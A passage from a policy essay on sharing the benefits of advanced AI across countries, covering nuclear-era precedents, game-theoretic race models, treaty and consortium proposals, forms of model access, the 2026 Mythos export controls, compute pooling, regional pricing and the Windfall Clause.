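Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so Miller's results do not show that Fuhrmann was wrong. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, including the one that made the plutonium for India's test. The evidence is reassuring about inspected power stations that run on imported fuel, but much less so about reprocessing plants or uninspected reactors. It also gives little reason to think that the promise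 of technology persuaded most countries to go without the bomb.

### What carries over to AI

Many AI proposals borrow from this bargain, and they are most plausible where they deal with chips. Like plutonium, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of them, which would be very hard to hide. Belfield accepts that the comparison would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same results with much less compute.

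Finished AI models are harder to track than nuclear material. An inventory can reveal that nine kilograms of plutonium have been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original is still there. An inspector could check who has enough chips to train or run a large model, but not how many people have a copy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that governments may refuse to show inspectors AI systems built for cyberattacks, because such weapons depend on secrecy. A rival that learns how one works can defend against it, whereas inspectors can count bombs without making them less powerful.

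Nuclear inspectors also have a physical test for suspicious material. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb makers prefer about 90 per cent. The test is imperfect because an enrichment plant can produce both, but inspectors can measure how enriched its output is. Nobody can test a general-purpose AI model this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small American drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. The company was not trying to make weapons, and much the same software helps to design medicines. Inspectors could watch what people asked such a model to do, but they could not tell from its weights whether its owner wanted drugs or poisons.

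The overlap also means that countries give up more by showing restraint. A country that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear electricity, but one that gives up building frontier AI may lose the profits, skilled jobs and independence that come with it.

Eisenhower could offer uranium to the world because the US government owned the country's enriched uranium, but the leading American AI models belong to companies. A president who promised foreign hospitals access to a model would have to pay its developer, persuade it or get a law through Congress. The developer could make the same promise, but a later government might forbid it to deliver. An AI agreement would probably need both the government and the developer to sign, and they might disagree about whether to serve a country that competes with the developer but poses no military threat.

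The leverage that worked on Taiwan could work for some kinds of AI access. Most power reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, and Miller counted only twelve countries that made the fuel rods for the most common type. An API gives a supplier even more control than reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut off access in minutes, but it can't cut off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

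The benefits of AI may also be much larger than those of nuclear aid. A government deciding whether to build a bomb would be unlikely to change its mind over €700,000 a year. If AI services added 5 per cent to the income of a country with a $20 billion economy, they would be worth $1 billion a year, and its government would think hard before breaking an agreement that provided them. It would also lose far more if the supplier tightened the terms later, as nuclear suppliers did after 1974. Before giving up building its own models, the government would need a clearer promise than Article IV. The agreement would have to state how much access the country would get and for how long, and let someone other than the supplier judge whether the country had broken the rules.

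## Could shared benefits slow a race between states?

A clear promise of access might satisfy a country that would otherwise buy its AI abroad. Such a promise offers much less to the United States and China, because each could plausibly be the first to build a far more powerful AI. If both expect the winner to take everything, both have reason to hurry and skip safety tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would take time and resources away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research.

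Rival states could agree in advance to share the gains from advanced AI. Each would then have less to lose by finishing second, and so less reason to take risks to win. Whether this would work depends on what they agree to share and whether each believes the other will keep its promise.

### A race for a prize of 100

The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. Two equally capable states compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The winner must give the loser a share s of the prize. Winning therefore brings (1 − s)V and losing brings sV, so the states are competing only for the difference, (1 − 2s)V. If both are spending x, one more unit raises a state's chance of winning by 1/(4x). It pays to keep adding units until the last one brings in no more than it costs, which happens when each state spends

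(1 − 2s)V / 4

With a prize of 100 and no sharing, each of the two states spends 25. If the loser gets a fifth of the prize, each spends 15. Each state still receives half the prize on average, so both are 10 better off.

Now suppose there is no sharing and one state is behind, so that its spending is only a times as effective as its rival's. Each state then spends

aV / (1 + a)²

This comes to about 14 each when a is 0.2 and about 25 each when a is 0.8. When one state is far ahead, both put less effort into the race because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader faces little threat.

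| Situation | Each side spends | Leader can expect, after spending | Laggard can expect, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, no sharing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Equal rivals, loser gets 20% | 15.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Laggard 20% as effective, no sharing | 13.9 | 69.4 | 2.8 |
| Laggard 20% as effective, loser gets 20% | 8.3 | 61.7 | 21.7 |
| Laggard 80% as effective, no sharing | 24.7 | 30.9 | 19.8 |

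A leader with a weak rival could offer it a fifth of the prize, or teach it enough to raise *a* from 0.2 to 0.8. The rival gains about as much either way. Promising a share of the prize leaves the leader about 8 worse off and reduces spending on the race, while sharing know-how leaves it about 39 worse off and nearly doubles what both sides spend. If the leader did both, it would have to promise about 22 per cent of the prize to bring spending back to 14.

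Even the cheaper offer leaves the leader worse off, so a state that is well ahead would make the offer only if it thought a calmer race would be safer. The example includes spending but not danger, so it can't show whether a calmer race would be safer.

### How large a share would make AI safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) includes the danger of a disaster in its model of a race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but a promised share of the benefits would lower it just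 as friendlier relations would.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of the n teams chooses

q = μ / (en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth qe more than losing, so the cut brings in εqe/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal.

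In this model, two teams with μ at 0.5 and e at 1 each choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the winner has to hand over a fifth of its prize, the loser ends up with a quarter as much as the winner, which lowers e to 0.75 and the risk only to 67 per cent. Handing over a third lowers the risk to 50 per cent. Removing the risk altogether would require handing over about 43 per cent, which is close to an equal split.

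Technology transfer can raise the risk of disaster by narrowing the leading team's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by the level of enmity between teams. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader teaches its rival until the lead is only 0.1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, so a transfer could also lower the risk.

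The share needed to keep a state from racing also depends on how much racing improves its chance of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and a moratorium. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. Suppose that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, which is worth 0 to both states, and that each has an even chance of winning if both pause. Each can then expect 1 − W/2 from pausing. If a state that breaks the pause is certain to win unless disaster strikes, it can expect 0.85, so pausing is better only if W is below 0.3, meaning that the loser gets more than 70 per cent of what the winner gets. But if breaking the pause raises a state's chance of winning only from 50 to 60 per cent, the loser needs to get only about 6 per cent.

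A promised share of the benefits would not make speed less useful to a state in a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

An unconditional share could also encourage cheating by making defeat less bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which defeat by a rival is as bad as catastrophe, but acknowledges that states would probably mind defeat less. Breaking an agreement could then be more tempting, it notes, because a state that cheats and still loses the race has less to fear. A state that breaks the safety rules should therefore lose its share.

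### When helping the laggard is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn as they compete. There are three levels of knowledge, and the technology is completely safe at the highest. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

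In this model, more enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, but helping the laggard catch up can raise or lower that risk. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning with what it knows, or if it doesn't much mind losing. Once it catches up, both states start using the technology, and the risk rises. But a laggard that badly wants to win and has a fair chance will take the risk of using technology it hardly understands. Catching up makes this laggard more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

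The case for giving technology to a laggard is therefore strongest when relations are worst, which is also when a leader is least likely to share it. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend that outsiders try to adjust the gap between the two, and think reducing the enmity may be better.

Even sharing safety research can increase risk. In one of their low-enmity examples, the laggard holds back when the most powerful version has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster. If researchers reduced that chance from 18 to 16 per cent, both states would start using the most powerful version, and the total risk would rise. A much larger reduction would bring the total risk back down.

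### If companies had no prize to win

Companies race too, and a newer model suggests that the prize is the main reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as they progress from the first AI that can automate AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4 per cent.

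The labs hurry partly because each wants commercial leadership and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. When Gan removes the contest for leadership first, more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk closes. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. The 75 per cent risk is a scenario assumption, not a measurement, and starting from 25 per cent lowers these figures to 69 and 44 per cent. The model does not include a promised share for the loser, but such a share would act on the contest, which is the larger cause in most of these results.

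Gan finds that if every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead. Helping a lagging lab catch up only partway makes it a stronger competitor, whereas complete sharing leaves no lead to compete for. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, so they would have a weaker effect.

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development or provide for sharing the prize, and under Gan's model it would not slow the race.

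### Paying with older technology

A leader could also offer its rival technology in exchange for leaving the race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the rival stops its research and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the rival starts researching again, the race resumes.

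Both states benefit. The leader is sure to be the first to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that decides the contest, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for the research. Accidents are also less common because only the leader tries out new discoveries, and it shares only those it has already tested.

A leader that shares technology keeps its word because the laggard could still catch up. Cash may not have this effect. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would widen every year until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing again while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, so the two might never reach a deal. However, Stafford and Trager also find cases in which cash works and technology does not.

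A deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one example with very high stakes, the deal works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three ahead, the leader sees no need to share. Some deals survive without perfect inspections, even when the laggard could do research in secret, or when it can't see what the leader has discovered and receives one piece of technology on a fixed schedule.

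But the laggard gets no new benefits once the leader makes its final breakthrough, and it must then bear the consequences of losing. The deal is therefore worth most when that breakthrough seems far away. If both states thought the next discovery might decide the race, the laggard could expect few further benefits.

The leader also has to share technology that the laggard could build on. A revocable subscription to the leader's model would not keep the laggard close enough to threaten a race. Even a copy of last year's weights might not be enough if the laggard's engineers hadn't learned how to train the next model. The deal depends on technology transfer in the narrow sense, which a non-proliferation official would want to prevent.

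### What the proposals offer

A frontier state could use benefits to recruit other countries or to protect its own lead. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), whose title echoes Atoms for Peace, proposes using them to recruit. Under this plan, the United States and its partners would regulate frontier AI at home and stop harmful capabilities from spreading. They would also share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, partly to offset the cost of regulation, and prevent countries outside the coalition from undercutting its rules.

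The United States might try to protect its lead by offering China defensive technology, such as an AI model that finds security flaws, if China stopped some dangerous projects and did not steal American models. It might offer Taiwan money and military protection in return for a secure supply of chips and stricter controls on sales to competitors. With a safer lead, American developers could spend longer on testing, but they could also use the time to get further ahead, so China would want proof that they were slowing down. If countries expect to be rewarded for giving up AI programmes, some may also start programmes so that they can be rewarded for ending them.

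*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory for advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above a set amount of compute outside it. They would receive the laboratory's scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. The laboratory might later earn income if it could build safe general-purpose systems. The plan calls for an equitable division among members but gives no formula, and it does not address whether governments could agree to the ban.

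*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that relies mainly on trade restrictions. An international body would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to sell them chips. A country that failed to enforce these bans could lose its certificate, so leaving enforcement to others would be risky. The same body, or another one, would share safe AI technology.

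Draft treaties are much more precise about restrictions than about benefits. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets numerical limits on training, but the article on benefits asks governments only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute them worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mainly offers members permission to run certain kinds of AI under international supervision, rather than payment. Other countries could not run these kinds of AI or own the chips for them.

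| Proposal | What a country gives up | What it gets | How it loses the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chips for Peace" | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated or spread harmful capabilities | Help that offsets the cost of regulation | By staying outside the coalition |
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Its own advanced AI development | Scientific results, then perhaps income | By not joining or not complying, which also cuts off chips and the equipment to make them |
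| Certification, by Trager and colleagues | Freedom to set weaker rules | Trade in AI products, possibly chips, and safe AI technology | By losing its certificate |
| Treaty draft by Miotti | AI above a compute limit | A promise to cooperate on sharing | No trigger stated |
| Superintelligence draft of 2025 | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Permission to run supervised AI | By being outside the agreement |

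In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals of this kind and judged benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives. But the treaty they recommend consists of compute thresholds, audits, reporting and verification, with no provision for sharing benefits.

Treaties that stop frontier development also stop some of the gains that members might have shared. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, for this reason, under most such proposals the limits are meant to end eventually. Until then, members could share existing models and the income from them. A country deciding whether to sign would have to compare those benefits with what it might earn by racing, and also consider the danger of a race.

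### Would the winner pay?

In the example with equal rivals, each state gains 10 by agreeing to share. But once the race is over, the winner can keep another 20 by refusing to pay, and its rival knows this beforehand. If each state thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, a promised 20 per cent is worth 10 per cent to the loser, and each spends 20 instead of 15. If neither believes the promise at all, they spend as much as they would without it.

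No court could make the United States or China pay what they had promised. Miotti's draft would have governments report dangerous AI projects to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. States often keep promises anyway, because they want trade and future agreements. The winner of a race would therefore still have some reason to pay if AI had made it richer but left it dependent on foreign chips and customers, but not if AI had made it so powerful that it needed no other country. A later government may also abandon a deal while the other side is complying, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

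Payment in advance protects the recipient but not the payer. If the United States paid China $100 billion to pause a frontier programme, China could spend the money on chips and start again. Making the payment easy to take back would give the United States more protection, but China might then lose the money after years of restraint. The two countries would also have to agree on the sum before anyone knew how much winning the race was worth.

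Escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money until both sides have complied, deals with some of this. In the example, each state could deposit 20 before the race. The loser would collect both deposits, and a state that broke the safety rules would forfeit its own. The winner then couldn't avoid paying. But if the prize turned out to be worth 1,000, the loser's fifth would be 200, and the winner could give up its deposit of 20 and refuse to pay more. Escrow therefore suits promises of a known size, such as the cost of regulating AI, better than a share of a prize whose value is unknown. The neutral party would also have to be safe from pressure by both sides.

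Rivals could own part of each other's AI companies from the start, so that nobody had to hand over a share afterwards. The winner's government could still cancel foreign shareholdings by law, so a stake is worth more if it comes with physical control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes schemes in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. A winner that refused to pay might then lose the use of its own data centres. But a loser could use its key to demand more than its share, and a state with a large lead might secretly build data centres that need no key.

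Releasing benefits in stages limits how much either side can lose at once. For example, China might pause one kind of training for three months, and the United States might deliver one older technology after inspectors had confirmed the pause. If either side cheated, the other would have lost only three months or one delivery. Neither should dismantle anything early on, because its ability to resume the race keeps the other side complying. Staging works less well near the end of the agreement, since a state that expects no further deliveries has little reason to comply.

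For most countries the problem is smaller, because they have no frontier programme to give up. They would adopt regulation and export controls in exchange for access and money, and could withdraw their cooperation if the benefits stopped. A deal between the United States and China would be far harder. It would have to start while the trailing state could still catch up, and the leader would have to keep supplying enough know-how to preserve that ability. The leader would probably agree only if it feared the race more than it feared its rival.

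## How can access be shared without spreading dangerous capabilities?

A country that accepts AI rules in exchange for access might use a frontier model to find security flaws in its hospitals' software, but a criminal could use the same model to find those flaws and steal patients' records. The company that runs the model can try to tell the two users apart only while it keeps the weights private. Once it publishes them, it can't see what people do with the model or take it back. Anyone who wants to share AI therefore has to decide what form of access to offer, and to whom.

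### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the provider can see | What the provider can take back | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application, such as an X-ray reader | One kind of task | How people use it, if it runs online | The online service and updates | It may not suit local needs |
| Structured access to a general model | Anything the filters allow, including building products | Requests and answers | All access, within minutes | Users get round the filters, or the supplier cuts them off |
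| Vetted access for trusted users | The same, with fewer filters | Requests, answers and who is asking | All access, within minutes | An approved user misuses it, and useful applicants are turned away |
| Shared compute pool | Train, adapt and run models of their own | Who uses the chips and how much, but often not for what | Future time on the chips, but not models already trained | A user builds something harmful |
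| Open weights | Run, study and alter the model without permission | Nothing | Nothing | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

Monitoring protects the public but reduces the recipient's privacy. A health ministry that uses a model through an API shows a foreign company its questions, and perhaps its patients' records. The ministry may prefer a weaker open-weight model that it can run privately.

Compute pools can be looser or stricter than the table suggests. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that rent out bare hardware from those that provide ready-made tools for building applications. Bare hardware gives skilled users the most freedom, but the operator knows little about what those users are doing. A pool that offered only tools for adapting models from an approved list would be easier to supervise and easier for beginners to use.

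### Who received the strongest models in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company instead let selected organisations use the model to check their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. British banks were due to get access that month. The European Union had largely been left out of the discussions, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, citing Politico.

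On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. The new partners included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic did not publish a list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one of the 14 that is not rich.

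According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations that met its security requirements and whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attackers compromised it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people through a few partners, because a fix Samsung makes to its phones also protects their owners in Senegal. But Senegal has fewer than 20 million people, so an attack on a bank or power company that serves only Senegal could not affect close to 100 million. Software written specially for such a company may therefore go unchecked.

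The American government soon restricted access further. In early June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted partners, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either version, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that, according to public reports, an American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards.

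Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations. Anthropic was to work out with the government when its other partners, including the foreign ones, would get it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Another American developer also started its next release with a small group of partners at the government's request, and it gave officials the partners' names.

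HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to keep foreigners from using frontier models. Officials had previously advised that using software over the internet was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the order in court. Whatever the court decides, a country that relies on structured access now has to consider that either the developer or the developer's government might cut it off. In February 2026 the T7 had asked the G7 countries for enforceable guarantees of durable access to models and compute. The United States is a G7 member, and it is hard to see how the others would enforce such a guarantee against it.

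### Can a developer make open weights safer?

Before giving a model away, a developer could try to make it less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model might still be good at hacking, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can repair a program can often find a way to break it. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, which is not hard to find.

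Removing training data may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. A model can translate leaflets or read X-rays well without being trained on instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and a user who wanted to restore that knowledge would first have to find it.

### Wide access or containment?

The best argument for wide access is that Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools for defence, while its Glasswing programme had admitted about 200 by June. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so there are plenty for others to find. Attackers can also target organisations that were left out. A bank in Lagos outside the programme can download an open-weight model and check its own systems without anyone's permission.

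Supporters of open models also fear that a few companies and two governments will hold too much power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries which depend on American or Chinese AI expose their economies, cultures and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. People who lost access to Fable 5 in June had no say, but they could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

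People who put containment first can reply that flaws take longer to fix than to find. Anthropic says the bottleneck for defenders is now checking, reporting and patching flaws. If everyone got a powerful model at once, an attacker could exploit a flaw the same day, while a hospital would have to wait for its supplier to write a patch and a technician to install it. Hospitals with few technicians would wait longest, so the countries that wide access is supposed to help could be hit hardest.

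How widely a model should be shared depends on what it can do. Defenders can eventually repair software, so the argument for wide access to a model that can hack gets stronger once they have had time to do so. Much depends on who gets the model first and how they use that time. The human body can't be repaired in a comparable way, and even a fast vaccine takes months to make and distribute. It is therefore reasonable to publish the weights of a translation model but withhold, for as long as possible, those of a model that could help design a pathogen.

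### A head start for defenders

Glasswing is meant to give software maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Suppose the maintainers of widely used software have 1,000 serious flaws to fix and can fix 100 a month. If attackers get a similar model after six months, 400 flaws will still be open. Fixing them all would take ten months, but no single company can arrange a delay that long if its competitors release their models sooner. If donors paid for enough extra staff to fix 200 flaws a month, the work would take five months.

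Funding repairs may therefore help more than a longer delay. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Partners can also use the credits to write patches, but people must still check and install them.

A developer can also release defensive tools before the general model. Anthropic's Claude Security uses models already on public sale to scan software and suggest patches. Anthropic also gives trusted security teams the tools that Glasswing's partners used. These tools are less risky than Mythos, but a published patch still shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

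Delay also holds up people who want the model for something harmless, such as teaching chemistry. Splitting one model into a filtered version and a version for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, gives these people most of its abilities right away. This works only if the filters hold. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It released Fable 5 within ten days, and the government's order followed almost immediately.

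### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Anthropic and the American government chose who received Mythos, but an international body could make such choices instead. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines one called the Frontier AI Collaborative, which governments and companies would run together. It would pool money from its members and from development programmes, then buy access from frontier developers or pay them to build something new.

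The Collaborative is partly modeled on Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. Gavi sometimes promises to buy a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, to give companies a reason to develop it. The Collaborative could similarly promise $20 million to the first developer whose model understands spoken Wolof to an agreed standard. It could also negotiate lower prices and get researchers closer access to a model than companies usually allow. Companies limit this access partly to stop competitors from imitating them.

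Ho and colleagues also describe a more speculative version of the Collaborative, which would control powerful AI of its own. Countries that joined a safety regime could use this AI, and the Collaborative would use it to fix flaws in vital infrastructure and to study threats before they became common. A state in an AI race might also worry less about falling behind if a neutral group had powerful AI too.

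AI powerful enough to do all this would be dangerous if misused. The Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use it for war, or admit only those that accepted the safety rules. Ho and colleagues are unsure whether it could spread the technology widely enough to be useful without letting it leak. They also doubt that the simpler version would be the best way to help poor people, whose problems have much deeper causes than a lack of AI.

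The Collaborative would also be vulnerable if it rented all its AI from one company. If that company had been Anthropic, the June 2026 order against foreign users would have cut off the Collaborative's members too. To avoid this, it would need suppliers in more than one country or a copy of some weights that it could run itself. Ho and colleagues mention a precedent: the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. An AI reserve could use a year-old model, which could keep clinics and schools going for a few weeks and would be less dangerous than the newest model if stolen.

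### Sharing chips between countries

Some governments would rather pool chips, or the money to buy them, and build AI themselves than rent AI that others have built. In *Compute as Power*, Connerly (2026) reports that speakers at Duke University argued for pooling because members could afford more computing power together than any could alone, and would depend less on a foreign cloud company.

India proposed a platform of this kind, called Maitri, at its summit in February 2026. It would share compute, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who led the working group behind it, said most countries wanted agency in AI as well as access. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Maitri would be voluntary and non-binding, and each country could adopt the parts it wanted. India itself plans to provide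 more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, as public infrastructure.

At the same session the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million hours of GPU time a year and has about 5 per cent of that. About 285 chips running continuously, less than 1 per cent of India's planned stock, would supply the full amount. Meta used as much in a week when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. The estimate is probably too low to cover every African company, and presumably describes the researchers and start-ups that could use the chips now. But it suggests that a small pool of chips could help them a great deal, and that they would not need enough compute in one place to train a frontier model.

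Other speakers were more doubtful. Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian philanthropies, said that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical to share compute between countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. Such delays might matter for a live service, but they would hardly affect a training job that takes three days. He also objected that many countries require certain data to stay within their borders, which is a more serious problem. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned that countries could end up with "white elephant" data centres that nobody has the data or skills to use.

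EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, links GPUs at seven sites. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) finds few clear uses that need machines in several countries, and no lasting way to pay for people in one country to use another's machines. Most European governments already have supercomputers, so they gain little by pooling them. A country with none has more to gain, but it might get the same benefit more simply from a grant of time at one large centre.

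The members of a pool also have to agree on how to divide its computing time. Suppose one country contributes 700 chips and four others contribute 75 each. If each gets back what it put in, the pool changes very little. If they divide half the time by contribution and half equally, the large country gets the equivalent of 450 chips and each of the others gets about 138. The large country has given up the use of more than a third of its chips, so it will want something in return, perhaps influence over which projects run first. Connerly warns that if the rules are unclear, the biggest contributors may end up dictating the allocation. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that owners will usually keep compute to themselves because it is so easy to meter and withhold.

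The pool could limit the size of each job, which would stop anyone from secretly training a frontier model. At Gitau's level of demand, few honest users would notice the limit. It would not stop someone from removing an open-weight model's safeguards, which takes much less compute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends published eligibility rules, with independent review and priority for public-interest projects. Reviewers could reject a careless proposal, but they would have more trouble with an applicant who lied.

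Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China with some AI strength, combine their compute, data and researchers to build frontier AI. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in such countries. If the plan succeeded, these countries would depend less on the United States and China, but there would be another set of dangerous model weights to guard.

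### Lower prices and the problem of resale

Controlled access can reach many more people if it costs them less. Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already charge different prices in different countries, as Dennis and colleagues point out. ChatGPT Plus cost the same everywhere in early 2025, but that August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with fewer features, in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month.

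People in rich countries may also claim a large discount meant for poorer ones, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and $4 in Kenya, and serving each customer costs the company $3. A million Kenyan subscribers would bring in a profit of $1 million a month. But the company loses $16 a month for each American who switches to the Kenyan price, so 62,500 of them would wipe out that profit. The company can make switching harder by requiring a Kenyan bank card or phone number, though some Kenyans don't have a bank card.

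Subsidies avoid part of the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities because a donor can choose who receives them. Mythos Preview cost users $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received, so Anthropic's credits mattered even to fairly large organisations. Donors could give similar credits to hospitals and universities in poor countries, much as they subsidise vaccines.

Reselling API access is more worrying than a cheap chatbot subscription because it also hides the user. A dealer could buy discounted access in one country and sell it to someone the developer had banned in another, and the developer would see only the dealer's account. The safest discounts therefore go to organisations the developer can identify, with a monthly limit close to what they need. A hospital with credits for 10,000 questions a month would have little to resell, and a jump to 10,000 a day would be easy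 to spot. A self-employed programmer in the same town would be harder to check and would probably have to pay the full price.

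## How could AI profits be shared across borders?

A hospital with discounted credits can use a model, but the profits stay with the company that owns it. To share those profits abroad, somebody has to collect the money and somebody has to decide who receives it. In most proposals, a company or a powerful government can stop the payments.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding contract now to give away part of any enormous profits they make later. What a company owes depends on its yearly profit before tax, measured as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The rates work like income tax bands. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company earning 2 per cent of it would make $2.4 trillion a year and owe the following:

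| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

That is 0.209 per cent of gross world product, or about a tenth of the company's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect better ones to replace them.

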